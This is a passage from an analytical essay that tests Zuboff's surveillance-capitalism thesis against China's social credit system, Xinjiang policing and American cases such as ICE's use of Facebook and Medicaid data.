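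AI could make the worry about prediction more realistic. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), which draws on a South China Morning Post report, describes an October 2026 study of AI in social rating by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate at Sichuan University's law school. Lin writes that rating systems turn people's online and offline activities into scores that officials use to assess risk and predict behavior. These scores may not seem to affect citizens' legal rights, but they can affect how citizens fare with healthcare, loans and government programs. Lin also sees benefits, citing a platform in Anhui province that combines data to find poor people who need help. He warns that without strict limits, detailed profiles could turn a tool for managing risk into one for surveillance.

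The predictive scoring that Lin, a legal scholar, warns about is closer to Zuboff's theory than the defaulter list is, because a predictive score can count against people before they have done anything wrong. But Lin's study gives no evidence that a national score is coming. Lin too describes the present system as fragmented, with only a limited number of cities rating their residents.

### Policy since 2020

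Since 2020 the central government has mostly tried to rein in local schemes and give the system a clearer legal basis. In December 2020 the State Council told agencies that blacklists and punishments needed a basis in law. MERICS found that officials had either ended the points pilots that went beyond legal requirements or made them voluntary. Knight attributes the reforms partly to criticism from the Chinese public. In November 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission published a draft social credit law for comment. The law had not passed by March 2025, when the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 23 measures for improving the system, covering government bodies, firms and individuals, and again called for punishments to follow the law. New rules on "credit repair", the procedure for clearing a bad record, followed in 2025 and 2026.

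The Chinese state produces scores on a large scale, but mainly for businesses. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* describes a program that turns data on firms' inspections, taxes, court judgments and civic conduct into public scores. According to China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026), the tax authority had rated 54.67 million businesses by June 2026 on how they paid taxes and social security contributions, and 18.15 million had taken steps to repair their records. A good record can also help a firm borrow. *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, by the consultancy ChoZan, reports that a national platform that shares firms' compliance records with lenders had facilitated 37.3 trillion yuan (about $5.18 trillion) in financing by February 2025.

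A business rating can still affect an individual, because the record of a one-person business, such as a noodle stall, is largely the owner's own record. More self-employed people have joined the tax authority's ratings since its new rules took effect in July 2025.

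## Whether Western democracies are moving toward the Chinese case

Zuboff wrote in 2019 that Chinese users are classified and lined up for prediction with every digital touch, "and so are we". She thought the same techniques were spreading in the West under different owners, and that Western countries could end up with a similar society unless they changed course.

### The likeness in 2019

Zuboff starts with ratings, noting that Uber, eBay and Facebook rank their users and that these are only the rankings people can see. An Uber rating resembles Sesame Credit more than a court blacklist, since a passenger with a bad rating can still take a taxi. In *The Global Age of Algorithm*, Nicholas Loubere and Stefan Brehm describe Daowei, a Chinese app where freelancers advertise their services and display their credit scores. Loubere and Brehm compare someone choosing a plumber on Daowei to a Westerner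 choosing a restaurant on Yelp.

Her next example is from January 2016, when senior Obama administration officials went to Silicon Valley after the terrorist attacks in Paris to ask for help against extremism online. One White House memo proposed that the companies build a "radicalism algorithm", which would use social media and other data to produce something like a credit score. Zuboff compares this with China's "character" score. But by her own description the algorithm was meant to rate online content, and a company can take down a video without scoring the person who posted it. The government was also asking rather than ordering, and the companies reportedly didn't want to look like "tools of government".

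Zuboff describes a better example a few pages earlier but leaves it out of the comparison. Geofeedia, an American startup, tracked the locations of protesters, including Greenpeace members and union organizers, and used social media to compute "threat scores" for individuals. Police departments were among its most prominent clients, so a company was using commercial data to score people for the state. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the government was using tech companies to build dossiers on people who had done nothing except speak lawfully.

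Zuboff reports that American and British financial firms had proposed deriving credit scores from social media, and that Facebook had filed a patent. She says these efforts receded only because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, threatened to intervene. Some lenders went ahead anyway. Loubere and Brehm write that Affirm, a San Francisco lender, had been experimenting with social media data on car buyers since 2013. Lenddo, a Hong Kong company, told borrowers' Facebook friends when they missed a payment, a practice similar to Chinese courts showing debtors' faces on public screens.

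Zuboff also describes a 2017 surveillance trade show in Shenzhen, where many American companies were selling cameras with facial recognition. A British distributor there regretted that Western countries were so far behind, but took comfort that what starts in Shenzhen "ends up in homes, airports, and businesses back in America". He was probably right that the cameras would reach America, but a camera can be used to guard a warehouse or follow a dissident, and its sale is little evidence of what the buyer may legally do with it.

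Finally, she quotes Rogier Creemers, who saw Silicon Valley's belief in fixing human problems with technology as akin to Beijing's social engineering. He thought that perhaps the most shocking thing about the Chinese agenda was "how similar it is to the path technology is taking elsewhere". This is convincing as a comparison of attitudes, but Creemers made it when he still expected a comprehensive database of scores.

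This evidence reasonably supports the claim that companies and officials in the West wanted some of the same capabilities. It is much weaker evidence that anyone had combined them.

### The fork in the road

Zuboff ends her chapter with a "fork in the road", where one branch leads to Shenzhen and the other to a digital economy under democratic control. She does not predict that the West will take the first. "This future does not yet exist," she writes of it, comparing it to Scrooge's dream of Christmas future. But she says the materials for it are already in place.

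Zuboff thinks law would keep a country from following China, but few countries had the kind of law she has in mind. She distinguishes two ways of resisting. A "counter-declaration" is a defensive measure, such as encryption or opting out of tracking, that protects the person who uses it but does not change the practice. A "synthetic declaration" replaces the practice with a different framework. She illustrates the difference with the Berlin Wall. East Berliners dug 71 tunnels under it and several hundred people escaped, but the wall stood until November 1989, when crowds demanded passage and the officer on duty at one crossing opened the gates.

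Zuboff argued that existing privacy and antitrust laws had not disrupted the growth of surveillance capitalism. She wanted laws against its basic operations, including taking human experience as data and trading in predictions of behavior. But by her account of the lending example, a regulator only had to threaten action, which suggests that weaker measures can sometimes work. She could answer that the regulator stopped one use of the data and left the companies free to keep collecting it.

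Zuboff's claim is hard to prove wrong because it is conditional. A democracy that lost its freedom would confirm her warning, but one that stayed free wouldn't refute it, since the condition for the warning may not have been met. A more limited test is whether Western governments have gained the kind of access to companies' data that she feared, and whether anything has stopped them.

### From a rival model to a "fusion scenario"

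Zuboff's later statements treat China differently. In February 2021, she answered written questions from the journalist Julia Angwin, shortly after publishing an essay in The New York Times on what she called an "epistemic coup", a takeover of what people can know and who gets to know it. *Understanding the Threat of “Surveillance Capitalism”* (Angwin, 2021) includes her account of the coup's four stages. First, companies claim the right to know people without their consent. Second, a gap opens between what people can know and what companies know about them. Third, algorithms that reward engagement spread false and inflammatory material. Finally, government by computation displaces democratic government.

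Zuboff told Angwin that any politician or oligarch with enough money could lease the targeting machinery and use it for politics instead of shopping. Her example was Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which she said had used online manipulation to depress Black turnout. No one in this account is sent to "the gulag or the camp". The danger also differs from the one in China because a candidate who rents a tool for an election does not own the system, and his opponents can rent it too. Zuboff mentions China only at the end of the interview, as a competitor. She says the liberal democracies must put forward a vision of a democratic digital future, just as China has asserted a vision that suits its authoritarian government.

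Zuboff developed the contrast a year later in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022). She argues that since at least 2010 the Chinese state has deliberately designed digital systems to support its rule at home and has exported them to dozens of countries. Western democracies had no such plan because they were torn between the attractions of surveillance and their own principles, and companies filled the gap. As a result, she argues, the West is stumbling into an "accidental dystopia" that private companies own and governments tolerate. The worst possibility, in her view, is a "potential fusion" of state and market surveillance.

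The article is harsher than the book. Zuboff now treats surveillance capitalism and democracy as rival orders, only one of which can survive: "It is not possible to have both." She no longer thinks regulation is enough and calls for abolishing the operations that turn behavior into a commodity. She also writes that democratic and illiberal governments alike depend on the companies for large-scale data extraction and prediction. If that includes China, it is hard to reconcile with her 2019 forecast that the Chinese state would own the whole apparatus.

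In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, her introduction to a series of essays by fellows at Harvard's Carr Center, Zuboff defines the "fusion scenario" as a bargain in which companies use their information capabilities to serve state power and the state protects their license to take people's data. She says the leading companies also want protection from democratic governments abroad. After Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, she wrote that the fusion had arrived in the United States. She was a little more cautious in an interview with El País in December 2025, saying the United States was on its way to a fusion scenario like China's.

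In the American bargain, the government and the companies each have something the other wants, and a company that loses the government's protection has a reason to stop cooperating. In China, as Zuboff described it, the state would not need to ask for cooperation. This difference matters for her remedy, even if the result is the same for the person under surveillance, because a legislature or a court can break up a bargain more easily than it can take control of surveillance away from the state it belongs to.

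Her language has also changed. In 2019 she rejected the comparison of tech companies to totalitarian rulers. The headline of her El País essay, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), calls the leaders of Big Tech "totalitarians-for-profit", though an editor may have chosen it. She argues in the essay that a group of corporate power brokers is responsible for a worldwide collapse of democracy, and that societies should abolish their business practices as they abolished slavery and child labor. Zuboff recalls that in November 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to lead the European Commission, presented her with an award in Berlin and promised that Europe would put rights and the rule of law first. Zuboff had thought Europe was the only power that could stop democracy's decline.

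### The police system in Xinjiang

If fusion means that a state gathers data from every part of life to predict what people will do, the clearest Chinese case is the policing of Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most Uyghurs live, rather than social credit. Loubere and Brehm, drawing on an article by the historian James Millward, describe checkpoints, iris scans, cameras with facial recognition and spyware that residents had to install on their phones. These feed a database that also covers people's families and friends, movements, shopping, and DNA taken at government medical check-ups. Algorithms then give each resident a public safety rating of safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. The police often detain those they consider a threat and send them to re-education centers.

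A debtor gets on the court blacklist after losing a lawsuit, while a Uyghur can get a bad score because of an inference from everyday behavior, without having broken any law. Zuboff's theory is about this kind of prediction, which social credit mostly lacks. Loubere and Brehm say that the Xinjiang system is not social credit, since Chinese rules don't allow officials to collect such data for social credit, but they argue that the two share a logic.

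Xinjiang fits the other half of her theory less well. In most of the measures Loubere and Brehm list, such as checkpoints, compulsory spyware and medical check-ups, the state collects the data itself, using police powers. Shopping records could have come from companies, but a government that can order people to install spyware doesn't need a company's advertising data to learn where they go. Companies' contribution is clearer in the equipment. *The Global Age of Algorithm* reports that firms from around the world were lining up to develop products for the Chinese surveillance market, and that police in Henan province had tried out facial-recognition glasses on railway passengers over the spring festival. So the state fused more with its equipment suppliers than with companies that held behavioral surplus.

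The detentions in Xinjiang are a serious problem for Zuboff's claim that the Chinese state sought "certainty without terror". The phrase holds if applied only to social credit, which she was writing about. But she was also describing the society that a full merger of state power and digital surveillance would produce, and in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government had taken such surveillance furthest, it was using the results to decide whom to lock up. Human Rights Watch and *Foreign Policy* had both reported on the region in February 2018, almost a year before her book came out.

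Re-education is also meant to change what people believe, which Zuboff considers a mark of totalitarian rather than instrumentarian power. In Xinjiang, the state used instrumentarian tools to select people for totalitarian treatment. This suggests that the two kinds of power can be used together, and that a state with good predictions may use more violence because it knows where to direct it. Zuboff came closer to this view in 2022, when she wrote of "digitally mediated violence from both state and market actors".

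### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The closest American case involves Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In March 2018 The Intercept, an American news site, reported that according to internal emails ICE had used private Facebook data to find and track a criminal suspect. The report, which Loubere and Brehm cite, shows that what Zuboff worries about can happen, since an enforcement agency used data that Facebook had gathered for its own business. But the case involved one suspect, and American police have long obtained phone and bank records in individual cases. Fusion in her sense would require something more like standing access to everybody's records.

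A second case is closer in scale, but its data came from a government program. According to Fortune's *Surveillance* page, the software company Palantir drew criticism in January 2026 over its ties to ICE and over a tool that tracks Medicaid data to find people to arrest. Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, so the government already had these records, and Palantir supplied the software. The government did not have to take over an advertising business, and the tool did not rely on behavioral surplus in the commercial sense.

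The Medicaid case is troubling because people gave their details to get medical care, and the tool uses those details to locate people for arrest. China's combined punishments similarly use a record from one area of life to penalize people in another. The two countries are alike in this respect, though the similarity comes more from government databases than from Silicon Valley's business model.

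Cory Alpert of the University of Melbourne argues in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it* (2026) that American tech giants are copying China's partnership between corporations and the state. Alpert sees the resemblance mainly in how company leaders behave, citing a conference in Washington in late 2025 where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent much of his time praising Trump, similar to how Chinese executives defer to Beijing. Such flattery is evidence that a company wants something from the government, but not that it has handed over its customers' data. Nvidia is also a weak example of corporate surveillance because its business is selling chips.

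### Whether the state was there all along

The best American example runs on government records, which fits Rob Lucas's criticism of Zuboff. Reviewing her book in New Left Review in 2020, he wrote that she has "strikingly little to say" about what Western states do. He lists PRISM, the American program for collecting data from internet companies that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, along with Britain's surveillance legislation and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He also has in mind examples from long before Google. Governments used punch cards to process data for Nazi concentration camps and for the internment of Japanese Americans, and in the 1970s the American corporation TRW held data on tens of millions of consumers while working closely with the CIA.

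The charge is somewhat unfair to the book. Zuboff writes about the turn to surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, about Snowden, and about officials who got posts removed without a court order by reporting them as breaches of a company's terms of service. Lucas grants that she acknowledges the state's part in nurturing the companies. But in her account, officials mostly come to the companies as customers or petitioners. If Lucas is right that the modern state gathered information from the start, then Western governments already wanted it before the companies made it cheaper to collect, and a commercial invention is not what is drawing them toward China.

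Lucas also makes a strong objection to the mechanism Zuboff proposes, in which competition drives companies toward total certainty about behavior. He replies that Google and Facebook earn nearly all their money from advertising, and that consumers have only so much to spend. Guaranteeing a sale to one advertiser takes it away from another, so it makes sense for a company to predict behavior just well enough to keep many advertisers bidding.

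A government that wants everyone to obey a rule has no such limit, because one person's obedience doesn't prevent another's. Pursuing guaranteed outcomes therefore makes more sense for a state than for an advertising company.

Lucas finds Zuboff unsure how to treat social credit. She calls it a logical conclusion of the Western trend, then gives reasons to discount it. He thinks she is unsure because she explains technology by the market it serves. He sees the same problem when her term "behavioral surplus" is applied to China, because a system built for social control has no innocent core service, comparable to Google's search engine, that the data could be surplus to.

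Loubere and Brehm explain the likeness differently. They see social credit as part of a worldwide financialization of governance, in which states adopt the methods and motives of finance to manage people. Lenders have long rated borrowers, and development programs that lend to the poor justify collecting intimate data as a way to reduce risk. Loubere and Brehm note that *The Economist* praised such methods in poor countries only months before it ran alarmed headlines about China. Under social credit, they argue, good behavior earns economic privileges, and the state benefits much as a shareholder collects dividends. The rich can take the rewards and avoid most of the penalties, while people without savings depend on their scores to make a living.

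This explains better than Zuboff does why the Chinese planners chose the word "credit", and why lenders in San Francisco and Hong Kong experimented with data about friends and social media without help from the Communist Party. But the essay dates from 2018 and relies on a general score that China never introduced. It suggests that algorithms might even make local officials unnecessary, whereas in Meritown the officials wrote the rules and bent them. It also calls the global trend apparently irreversible, which leaves no room for the choice of paths that Zuboff describes.

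A more common objection, which has considerable merit, is that courts, elections and a free press make the comparison superficial. The Intercept could publish ICE's internal emails, and the American Civil Liberties Union could attack police surveillance in public. One of the Carr Center essays that Zuboff introduces describes how Brazil's Supreme Court banned the social network X for 40 days for failing to comply with legal requirements. A Uyghur with a bad safety score has no comparable recourse.

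Zuboff would agree that these institutions matter, since her fork depends on them. But she argues that instrumentarian power "does not confront democracy but rather erodes it from within", so a country can keep its courts and elections while they lose control over the people who run its information systems. Brazil is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because a court there enforced its rules on a very large company. American immigration enforcement supports the argument better, because noncitizens cannot vote in federal elections, and someone whom agents arrest at home may never learn which database supplied the address.
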